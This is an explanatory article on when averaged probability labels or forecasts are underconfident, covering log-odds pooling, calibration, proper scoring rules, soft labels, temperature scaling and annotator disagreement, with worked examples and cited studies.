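# When a model should be more confident than the averaged supervision it learned from

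## Averaged forecasts, calibration and what a model learns from them

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that states how likely an event is. When several people forecast the same event, the usual way to combine their forecasts is to average them. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research on this practice in *Forecast combinations*. They trace it back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. They report that simple averages are still hard to beat. Developers of machine-learning models also use averages. They often collect labels from several supervisors, which are people or other models that supply the targets a new model trains on. Where the supervisors disagree, the developers train the new model on averaged supervision, which is the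 mean of the supervisors' probabilities or the share of their votes.

An average of probabilities, unlike an average of guesses at an ox's weight, can be less confident than the combined evidence warrants. Suppose two forecasters each put 80% on a bill passing. If both read the same report, 80% is a fair summary of what they know between them. If one read the report and the other talked to the committee's chair, each has a reason that the other lacks, and a person with both reasons would usually go above 80%. The average is 80% in either case, so a model that trains on it learns to output 80%. The model could output more by moving the probability further from where it stood before any evidence came in, which forecasters call extremizing or, more plainly, sharpening.

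### Odds, evidence and the base rate

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a version of the puzzle that can be solved by hand. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each estimate the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip land heads and correctly answers 2/3. The best combined answer is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips. The forecasters give the same answers either way, so no formula that uses only those answers can be right in both cases.

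The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1−p). The base rate, meaning the frequency of the event before any evidence about the particular case, is 50% here, so the odds start at 1. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. One head gives odds of 2, which is a probability of 2/3, and two heads give odds of 4, which is 80%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition, so pieces of evidence that are independent once the truth is fixed add up. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%.

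In the bill example, the base rate is 50%, so a forecaster at 80% holds evidence that multiplied the odds by 4. If the two forecasters' evidence is wholly separate, the pooled odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) use the word "synergy" for results like this, which fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, a philosophy paper on how to revise one's own probability after learning someone else's.

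The pooled probability depends heavily on the base rate. If only 20% of such bills pass, each forecaster has moved the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, and the pooled probability is 98%. If 80% pass, neither forecaster has learned anything, and the pooled probability stays at 80%. If 90% pass, both forecasters have evidence against the bill, and the pooled probability falls to 64%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, object on these grounds to the common practice of always pushing averages away from 50%. If forecasters share a starting point of 70%, an average of 60% reflects evidence against the event, and pushing that average towards 100% contradicts their private evidence.

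### Calibration and two ways of scoring

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. They are underconfident when they are on the whole too close to the base rate, and overconfident when they are too far from it. In the coin example, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is underconfident if they watch separate flips. When both see heads, the average is 2/3 and the correct probability given both flips is 4/5. When one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 1/3, but the correct probability is 0 because the tails proves that the coin is fair. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident in general.

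Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains on 10% and 50% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but can tell people which days are more likely to be rainy.

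Telling the two forecasters apart requires scoring each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 on log loss, compared with 0.17 and 0.51 for the one who separates the days.

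| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Log loss if the event happens | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 94% | 0.004 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The last column keeps rising, and it reaches infinity for a forecaster who gives 100% to something that fails to happen. Suppose the true chance is 94% and the forecast is 80%. The forecast's excess caution adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score and 0.08 to the expected log loss. If the true chance is instead 80% and the forecast has been sharpened to 94%, the Brier score rises by the same 0.02, but the log loss rises by 0.11. Log loss therefore penalizes wrongly assuming that two supervisors had separate evidence more than wrongly assuming that they shared it.

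Both penalties are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a weather forecaster whose pay equals the probability she gave to the actual weather. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She would earn 0.54 on average by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by announcing that sun is certain. A model trained on such a score would make very confident forecasts because the score rewards them, regardless of the evidence.

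### What a model learns from averaged labels

Models mostly train on squared error or on cross-entropy, which are the Brier score and log loss with a fractional label allowed in place of the yes-or-no outcome. Because both are proper, one can work out where training leads. Write x for the model's input, y for the averaged label, q for the model's output and m for the expected value of y among cases with that input. The slope of the expected squared error with respect to q is

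2(q − m),

which is zero exactly when q = m. For cross-entropy the expected loss is −m ln q − (1−m) ln(1−q), and its slope is

(q − m) / (q(1 − q)),

which is again zero only at q = m. Nor is this a peculiarity of two formulas. Neyman cites a result of Banerjee and colleagues from 2005, by which the expected value minimises the expected loss for a whole family of penalties that includes these two.

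A flexible enough model, with enough data, outputs the average label given its input. If the supervisors average 80% on a certain kind of case, the model learns to output 80%, and more labels of the same kind only bring it closer to that figure. The loss does not reward it for taking into account that the supervisors had separate evidence. The model may even average a second time. If it can't distinguish two equally common cases, and the supervisors averaged 70% on one and 90% on the other, it outputs 80% for both.

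Training a model on individual votes instead of their average does not change the target it learns. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels (targets that are probability distributions over the classes) with a procedure that draws one annotator's vote at random for each example at the start of every pass through the data. They proved that the two methods have the same expected loss, and that the expected gradient with respect to the model's final scores is the model's distribution minus the annotators', which is zero when the two agree. Their experiments used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with a distribution of human labels for each. With the full distributions available, the two methods performed almost equally, with a log loss of 0.505 for sampled votes and 0.510 for soft labels, against 0.728 for networks trained only on the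 majority's choice. With just five votes per photograph, sampling did somewhat better (0.560 against 0.586), so the choice of method can matter when labels are scarce. They measured log loss against the annotators' own distribution, so the results show how well the networks reproduced that distribution, but not whether the annotators were collectively underconfident about the photographs.

If the labels were outcomes, coded as ones and zeros, the same derivation would give the probability of the event given the input. Averaged supervision gives that probability only where the supervisors' average equals it.

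### Averaged probabilities and vote shares

"The average of the labels" can mean the average of annotators' probabilities or of their votes, and the two call for different corrections. Suppose ten annotators each think it 60% likely that a comment breaks a forum's rules. Averaging their probabilities gives a training target of 60%, but averaging their votes gives 100%, because all ten vote yes. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) similarly distinguishes the soft labels of CIFAR-10H, where every annotator puts all the weight on one class, from soft labels that pool each annotator's own distribution over the classes.

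What a vote share implies about the truth depends on how accurate and independent the annotators are. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a base rate of 50%, and each annotator is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds of yes by 4, and each no vote divides them by 4. If eight of ten annotators vote yes, the two no votes cancel two of the yes votes, the odds are 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, and the chance that yes is correct is 99.98%. If the annotators are right only 55% of the time, the same votes give a 77% chance, slightly below the vote share. If annotators who are right 80% of the time all make the same mistakes, they always vote together, so the share is always 100% but the chance of being right is 80%.

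Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, proved a version of this for independent annotators. As the crowd grows, the vote share settles at a fixed value for each true answer, for instance 80% yes when the answer is yes. A calibrated probability would then be close to 100%, because the share reveals the answer, but the share itself stays at 80%. It becomes calibrated in the limit only if the annotators' average accuracy is 100%.

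Across 39 datasets labelled by people, Singer and colleagues found that majority-vote shares were underconfident, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates and weights the votes accordingly, was overconfident, with an average gap of 14 points. Singer and colleagues also proved that the ideal Bayesian combination is calibrated whenever its assumptions hold, so the assumptions or the estimated error rates must have been wrong. Shared mistakes are a plausible cause, because the method treats them as independent confirmation. Crowds of language models showed the same pattern of underconfidence with majority voting and overconfidence with Dawid-Skene, but that evidence comes from only two datasets.

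### Where the idea of sharpening came from

The usual formula for the correction, which multiplies the log-odds by a constant, is older than the models. It is called the Karmarkar equation, after work that Karmarkar published in 1978. Psychologists later applied it to human judgment, where the evidence had long looked contradictory. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. People's answers looked underconfident when cases were grouped by their objective probability, but overconfident when cases were grouped by the stated answer. Random error around a true judgment can produce both patterns. Calibration, as used here, groups cases by the stated answer.

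Far more data became available in the 2010s, when IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored tournaments in which large numbers of people forecast world events. Mellers and colleagues showed in 2014 that sharpening could improve the combined forecasts. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, which Baron and colleagues published the same year, offered two explanations. First, near 0% and 100% there is more room to err towards the middle than away from it, so random error pulls the mean towards 50%. Second, each forecaster moves towards 50% to allow for their own ignorance, and that adjustment is too large for a group whose members know different things.

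Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models, which hedge towards 50% and often answer something like 60% where 85% would be right. They suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. The system they describe in *AIA Forecaster* has several AI agents research a question independently, reconciles their answers and then sharpens the result by moving it away from 50%. They cite Baron and colleagues for the sharpening step and report large gains from it. But sharpening doesn't always help, and in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log-odds of averaged AI forecasts by a fixed 1.73 slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

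## Deciding whether the model predicts an outcome or people's opinions

A model that outputs 70% for a photograph of a mole could be predicting the chance that a biopsy will find melanoma or the share of dermatologists who would call the mole a melanoma. The same training labels can serve for both, but disagreement among the supervisors means something different in each case, so developers have to decide which one the model should predict before they consider sharpening.

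If the target is a fact that will be settled, such as a biopsy result or an election, each supervisor's label is evidence about it, and sharpening the average may make the model more accurate. But when the model is predicting how people judge something, such as whether a joke is offensive or what an ambiguous sentence means, it should predict the spread of labels, so sharpening a 70 to 30 split would make the prediction wrong.

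### One split, two readings

Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a skin lesion. Seven diagnose melanoma and three diagnose a harmless mole, so the averaged label is 70% melanoma.

If the model is predicting the biopsy result, the dermatologists' opposing votes cancel, leaving four for melanoma. If the dermatologists make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on melanomas and moles, each of those four votes multiplies the odds of melanoma by 3 when they are right 75% of the time, and by 1.5 when they are right 60% of the time. The final odds also depend on the base rate of melanoma.

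| Share of such lesions that are melanoma | Chance of melanoma if each dermatologist is right 75% of the time | Chance of melanoma if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |

Three of the four figures are above 70%, but the last is far below. Shared mistakes would move all four back towards the base rate.

If the model is predicting expert opinion, 70% is the estimated chance that another dermatologist would diagnose melanoma. If the true share is 70%, a model that outputs 99% has an expected Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for outputting 70%, and its expected log loss is more than twice as high. Ten votes are a small sample, and the share among all dermatologists could easily be 55% or 85%, but that uncertainty is a reason to collect more votes rather than to sharpen the prediction.

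There is good evidence that votes on skin lesions carry information about the diagnosis. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, accuracy rose from 56.9% with one vote per image to 74.9% with eight and 78.2% with all the votes, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. On hard images, though, the experts' majority can be almost useless for predicting the diagnosis. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six experienced dermatologists 190 images that several neural networks had all misclassified and 80 that the networks had all classified correctly. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the recorded one, which usually came from a biopsy, was 0.61 on the easier images and 0.08 on the hard ones. The dermatologists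 still agreed with one another somewhat more than chance on the hard images (kappa 0.275). Sharpening their majority view on such images would mostly produce confident mistakes. This result does not carry over to ordinary lesions, because the hard images were chosen for the networks' failure on them.

A biopsy result is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined tissue from 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. The panel overruled the local pathologist in 14.9% of cases. Developers who choose "the biopsy result" as their target therefore have to specify whether they mean one pathologist's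 report, a panel's majority diagnosis or what later happens to the patient.

### Calibrating to majority votes

Developers often skip the choice and take a majority vote, which turns a 70 to 30 split into a single label. They then adjust the trained model's confidence to fit those labels, usually by temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, which developers choose to minimise log loss on labelled examples held out from training. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them.

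Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that majority votes are the wrong target for this adjustment when annotators genuinely disagree. Their target is the annotator distribution, the probability that a randomly chosen expert would assign each label. When a model calibrated this way is 70% confident in a label, a randomly chosen expert agrees with it 70% of the time.

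They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, majority votes lead to a temperature that is too low. Take a group of images that 70% of annotators label "cat" and 30% label "dog", and suppose the model gives "cat" 90%. Write z for the difference between the two logits, q for the model's probability of "cat", m for the target and T for the temperature. The slope of the log loss with respect to 1/T is

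z(q − m).

The majority vote is "cat" for every image in the group, so m = 1, the slope is negative, and lowering the temperature always reduces the loss. With the annotators' split as the target, m = 0.7, so the slope is positive while q is above 0.7, and raising the temperature reduces the loss. The fitted temperature is a compromise between these images and the clear ones, but it is lower with majority votes than with the annotator distribution. The proof assumes that the model's confidence already exceeds the annotators' level of agreement, as it does in this example.

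Tao and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data with three clusters of points. Two clusters had clear labels, and in the third the annotators split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on the majority labels and measured its expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling reduced the error against majority votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Two other standard calibration methods gave almost the same error against the annotator distribution, about 9.7%, and for all three methods the error was concentrated in the ambiguous cluster.

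The same bias appeared with real annotators. On CIFAR-10H, where each photograph has about 50 human labels, the fitted temperature for one network was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with the annotator distribution. A raw probability of 99.8%, or log-odds of 6, becomes 95% at the lower temperature and 87% at the higher one. The error against the annotators was 4.29% at the lower temperature and 1.51% at the higher. More flexible methods did not help when fitted to majority votes. But a single randomly chosen vote per image worked about as well as the full distribution, with an error of 1.53%, so the correction doesn't require many labels per image.

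Tao and colleagues also report large improvements on photographs of skin lesions, where calibrating to votes is harder to defend. They had no real panels for these images, so they simulated nine dermatologists who disagreed with the recorded diagnosis at fixed rates. A simulated dermatologist recognised a melanoma 73% of the time. Calibrating to these votes reduced one network's error against them from 18.72% to 9.76%, but it also meant aiming for about 73% confidence in melanoma on lesions recorded as melanoma. That is reasonable for a model of dermatologists' opinions, but a clinic that wants to predict the diagnosis should calibrate to the recorded diagnoses, because the simulated mistakes would only make the model underconfident.

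### Training on the full distribution

Several recent studies also use the annotator distribution during training. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. They compared training on these distributions, called soft labels, with training on majority votes. They used datasets of ambiguous photographs, the politeness of text, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the model's distribution and the annotators', by 32% on average. Some improvement was to be expected, because training on soft labels minimises that distance. Stronger evidence is that accuracy rose from 51.75% to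 55.30% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. The uncertainty of the models trained on soft labels also tracked disagreement among annotators more closely.

Whether such models look well calibrated depends on the comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on ChaosNLI and measured their calibration error against both references:

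| Training labels | Error against majority votes | Error against the annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Full distribution | 0.098 | 0.031 |

Suppose 62% of annotators think that one sentence follows from another, and the model outputs 62%. If the majority answer counts as correct, the model looks underconfident on every such item, but only because the majority is treated as the truth. This is a reason to sharpen the model's predictions only if the model is meant to predict the majority answer.

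Kohli also tested label smoothing, a cheaper alternative to collecting many labels, which mixes the same amount of uncertainty into every majority label. Smoothing brought the models closer to the annotators on average, but didn't help them tell ambiguous items from clear ones. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with the annotators' real label distributions. About ten annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but ranking items by how much people disagree about them took 20 to 50.

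Calibration figures from other studies are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a calibration error of 0.0185 with soft labels and 0.0704 with majority votes. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges, which compare two answers, to predict the share of annotators who would prefer each. Their best version used a reward based on the Brier score. It reduced one model's calibration error from 0.129 to 0.088 and its Brier score from 0.142 to 0.095. Temperature scaling alone gave a slightly lower calibration error, 0.083, but a much worse Brier score, 0.122. The "annotators" were all one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing different personas, so these figures do not show how well the judges would predict disagreement among people.

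### Disagreement that is simply a mistake

These studies mostly treat disagreement among annotators as something to preserve. But some of it comes from people misreading the question or clicking the wrong button, and there is no reason to train a model to reproduce those mistakes.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons again without being told whose they were. In one item, the first sentence put the price of newspaper inserts at perhaps as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it at up to $5. Two annotators chose "neither", one chose "follows" and one chose "contradicts". The last two both rejected their own reasoning in the second round, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted their labels as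 errors and kept only "neither". A model trained on the original labels would have learned to give half its probability to answers that these annotators later withdrew. However, the other two annotators still accepted the reasoning for "contradicts", so the case is not entirely clear-cut.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed labels that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted, which reduced the number of distinct labels across the dataset from 878 to 749. They found at least one such mistake in 37.6% of the items. But an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement was real. Removing the mistakes would sharpen the target for some items and leave others unchanged, which no single sharpening factor can do. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check the reasons for labels, and reports better predictions of human label distributions than with the original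 human procedure.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a more general test. They separate disagreement into the difficulty of the item, stable differences between annotators and momentary slips. If difficulty accounts for most of the disagreement, they recommend assuming one shared answer and training on the consensus. If stable differences account for most of it, they recommend training on distributions, or predicting each annotator or group separately. In the VariErr data, they found that acceptance of a label varied slightly more with who judged it than with the item, and that some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning. They concluded that the task is closer to one with several valid answers. That conclusion is tentative, because there were only four annotators and the two sources of variation were similar in size.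 They also acknowledge that a mix of specialists and novices could produce the same stable disagreement even if one side were wrong.

### Preferences that contain mistakes

Many labels mix facts with opinions. For example, chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers like the ones they choose. An annotator may choose an answer because it is shorter, a matter of taste, or because they missed a false claim in it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements in such data to length, format, personal taste and whether the chatbot should have refused the request. According to figures cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagree on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points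 out that some annotators answer without having had any view, and a split among such answers describes neither a fact nor an opinion.

Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice can reveal how often they slip. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A, but everyone accidentally picks the answer they don't prefer 10% of the time. A then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the votes. If the annotators judge the pair again and slip independently, 18% of them will contradict themselves. Developers can use that figure to work out the 10% slip rate, and then the true share of 80%. Moving the target from 74% to 80% sharpens it, but only to the share of people who prefer A. When repeat judgments aren't available, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) suggests looking for votes that are unusual for the person who cast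 them, since these are the most likely to be inconsistent.

Asking an annotator the same question twice can't reveal a false belief that they hold both times. For the factual part of a preference, developers can ask experts to check the claims in each answer, preferably with sources that the annotators lacked. Later outcomes are better evidence than expert checks, because experts can share a mistake. If the two answers are computer programs, developers can run both and record which one passes the tests. They can then train the model to predict the test results and, separately, which program people find easier to read, and consider sharpening only the first prediction.

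## Why an average can be too cautious or too confident

Once developers have chosen an outcome as the target, they need to know whether the supervisors' average is too close to the base rate or too far from it. If the supervisors are calibrated and sometimes disagree, the average is too close, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Real supervisors also make mistakes. Depending on the mistake, the average may need more sharpening, none, or shrinking back towards the base rate.

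### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is always underconfident if it gives weight to forecasters who sometimes disagree. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the theorem to forecasts of any quantity, such as next quarter's economic growth. Their proof compares expected squared errors, and rearranging the algebra slightly also shows how underconfident the average is.

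Write Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), Xᵢ for the forecast of supervisor i, and A for the plain average of the forecasts. The best straight line for predicting Y from a forecast has a slope equal to their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, divided by the variance of the forecast. For a calibrated forecast that slope is 1, because the event becomes one point more frequent with every point added to the forecast. Each supervisor therefore satisfies

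Cov(Y, Xᵢ) = Var(Xᵢ),

and averaging both sides over the supervisors gives

Cov(Y, A) = mean of Var(Xᵢ).

The right-hand side has two parts. One is Var(A), the variance of the average from question to question. The other is disagreement within a question: take the variance of the forecasts around their average on each question, average it over all the questions, and call the result W. Calibrated supervisors all have the base rate as their long-run mean, so the two parts add up exactly and Cov(Y, A) = Var(A) + W. Dividing by Var(A) gives the slope of the outcome on the average:

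slope = 1 + W / Var(A).

The average can be calibrated only if the slope is 1, which requires W = 0, meaning that the supervisors never disagree. If the supervisors have unequal weights, W becomes a weighted variance and the rest of the argument stays the same. With a slope of 1.5, the event's frequency moves 15 points from the base rate for every 10 points that the average moves, so the average needs a sharpening factor of about 1.5 on the probability scale. This factor is approximate because the slope describes the best straight line, and the true relation can be curved.

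Two supervisors are enough to check the formula. Suppose the base rate is 50%, and each supervisor sees a separate signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Each then says 80% or 20%. Both signals are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so the supervisors agree on 68%. When both say 80%, the event happens 64/68 = 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. The variance of the average is 0.68 × 0.3² = 0.0612, and W is 0.32 × 0.3² = 0.0288. The formula gives a slope of 1.47, and 0.5 + 1.47 × 0.3 = 0.941, which matches the 94.1% above. In log-odds, the same correction is a factor of 2.

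The average is still better than either supervisor alone. A single supervisor has an expected Brier score of 0.160, the average has 0.131, and the sharpened average has 0.118, so averaging gives most of the improvement available here.

Satopää and Ungar explain the loss through variance. A calibrated forecaster with no information always states the base rate, so the forecasts have no variance, and the variance grows as the forecaster learns more. Forecasts that correctly combine several people's evidence should therefore vary at least as much as those of the best-informed person in the group. In the two-signal example, each supervisor's forecasts have a variance of 0.090 and the correct combined forecasts have 0.132, but the average has only 0.061, as if it came from someone who knows less than either supervisor. Medians and trimmed means have much the same defect. *Combining Information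 from Multiple Forecasters* proves that if forecasters use their information accurately, a combined forecast that always stays strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice.

The correction can be much larger than 1.47. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two experts who forecast rain. In the first third of the period, Expert 1 says 1/3 every day and Expert 2 says 2/3. In the middle third, both say 1/3. In the last third, Expert 1 says 2/3 and Expert 2 says 1/3. Each expert says 2/3 in only one third of the period, so if both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first third and 2/3 of the days in the last. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days taken together. The first third already accounts for all of that rain, so it can't rain in the middle third. The average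 forecast of 1/3 in the middle third should therefore have been 0, and the average of 1/2 on all other days should have been 2/3. The correct probability rises by 2/3 when the average rises by 1/6, which is a slope of 4. For someone who prepares for rain whenever its chance is above 1/2, the average is exactly at the threshold on days when they should prepare.

Finding the slope didn't require a record of outcomes in either example, because W and Var(A) depend only on the forecasts. Developers who trusted their supervisors to be calibrated could compute the slope from a long record of labels. This is compatible with the coin example, in which the same pair of answers had two different right combinations. It takes many pairs of answers, not just one, to show how often two people disagree.

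Even then, the slope only describes the average over many questions. In the paper with the coins, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar built an example where every forecast stays the same while the right combined answer changes. Suppose two calibrated supervisors each say 70% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, independently of each other. W and Var(A) are both 0.02, so the slope is 2, and the straight line gives 90% when both say 70%. But the supervisors would also be calibrated if the event happened on every question where both say 70%, 40% of those where they disagree and 20% of those where both say 30%, or if it happened on 80%, 60% and 0% of them. In all three versions, the right answer when both say 70% is above 70%, so sharpening is justified, but the forecasts don't determine how much to sharpen for that pair.

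Models used as supervisors have the same problem. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) studies ensembles, which are groups of neural networks whose probabilities developers average. Suppose one network gives "cat" 70% and another gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%. The networks' average confidence in their own answers is 65%, but the ensemble's answer, "cat", gets only 55%. An ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average, because it gives a single answer, while each member's confidence is in its own top answer. Wu and Gales show that if the members and the ensemble were all calibrated on the same groups of images, the ensemble could be no more accurate than its average member. Developers use ensembles because they usually are more accurate, so the members and the ensemble usually can't all be calibrated on the same groups. In experiments on CIFAR-100,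 a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging calibrated networks lowered confidence and left the ensemble miscalibrated. Wu and Gales recommend calibrating the ensemble's final prediction instead of the members.

The plain average can also be exactly right when the supervisors differ. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which formula suits which situation. Suppose a question is ambiguous, and the event has a 30% chance on one reading and an 80% chance on the other. If the readings are equally likely, the answer is the average, 55%. If the same two numbers come from separate evidence about one clear question with a base rate of 50%, the odds multiply and the answer is 63%. The theorem doesn't apply to the ambiguous question, because each supervisor has stated a probability for one reading and isn't calibrated for the outcome as a whole.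 Both answers are above 50%, so a test that only counted correct yes-or-no predictions would score both formulas the same here.

### Sharpening less as the evidence overlaps

Most supervisors share some, but not all, of their evidence. Satopää and colleagues built the partial information model for this case. They treat all the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, some for and some against. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the pieces and states the probability that the whole pool adds up to more than zero.

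In the simplest version the base rate is 50%, each of N forecasters sees the same share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of that share in common. The sums follow a bell curve, so the natural scale is the probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated probability to its left. A forecast of 50% has a probit of 0, 80% has 0.84 and 97.5% has 1.96. The scale behaves much like log-odds. To combine the forecasts, one averages the probits and multiplies the result by

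g √(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The quantity g converts the average of what the forecasters saw into an estimate of the total. With no overlap, g equals N, which adds up the forecasters' evidence. With complete overlap, g is 1 because everyone saw the same pieces. The square roots account for the group having left less of the pool unseen than any one forecaster has.

Suppose each forecaster sees 30% of the pool and all of them say 80%:

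| Overlap between any two forecasters | Factor and right answer, 2 forecasters | Factor and right answer, 10 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65, giving 99% | Impossible |
| 50% | 1.44, giving 89% | 2.26, giving 97% |
| 80% | 1.14, giving 83% | 1.28, giving 86% |
| 100% | 1, giving 80% | 1, giving 80% |

One cell in the table is impossible because ten supervisors with separate 30% shares would hold three times the evidence that exists. In large panels of well-informed supervisors, the evidence has to overlap. For two forecasters, going from no overlap to 50% removes most of the correction, so a developer who treats partly shared evidence as separate will sharpen the average far too much.

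The factor also depends on how much each forecaster knows. With two forecasters and 50% overlap, it is 1.36 if each sees 10% of the pool and 1.89 if each sees 60%. The pattern seems to be reversed in forecasting tournaments, where averages needed less sharpening the more expertise the forecasters said they had. The averages of superforecaster teams, made up of the tournament's best performers, often needed hardly any. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since people who know most of what there is to know, and discuss it in a team, have little to add to one another's forecasts.

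They also proved a result about the probit average that doesn't assume every pair of forecasters overlaps equally. They took the probit of an imaginary forecaster who has seen all the group's evidence and divided it by the group's average probit. When this ratio is above 1, the average should be sharpened. The ratio varies between questions and can take any value, including negative ones when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. But it exceeds 1 more than half of the time whenever the forecasters hold different amounts of evidence, so sharpening the average slightly is more likely to help than to harm.

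This is weaker support for sharpening than it may sound. "More than half" could be 51%, and a large step can overshoot on the same questions where a small one helps. The proof also assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the base rate is 50%.

Satopää and Ungar's simulations, which used numerical forecasts instead of probabilities, show the same dependence on overlap. Five forecasters each knew between 12% and 20% of the relevant information. When their information did not overlap, the best sharpening factor for the weighted average was 5.01, and sharpening reduced the mean squared error from 0.70 to 0.20, close to the minimum possible. When they shared a large common core of information, the best factor was only 1.30, and the error fell from 0.79 to 0.78. The optimal combination would have reached 0.68 by adding the forecasts of four members and subtracting three times the forecast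 of the fifth, who knew only the common core, so that the shared information counted once. Sharpening can't make this correction because the average doesn't preserve the individual forecasts.

They found the same pattern in real data on concrete strength. The average of two statistical models that used separate measurements needed a factor of 1.70, which reduced its squared error from 156 to 133. For two models that shared some measurements, the factor was 1.44 and the error fell from 177 to 170.

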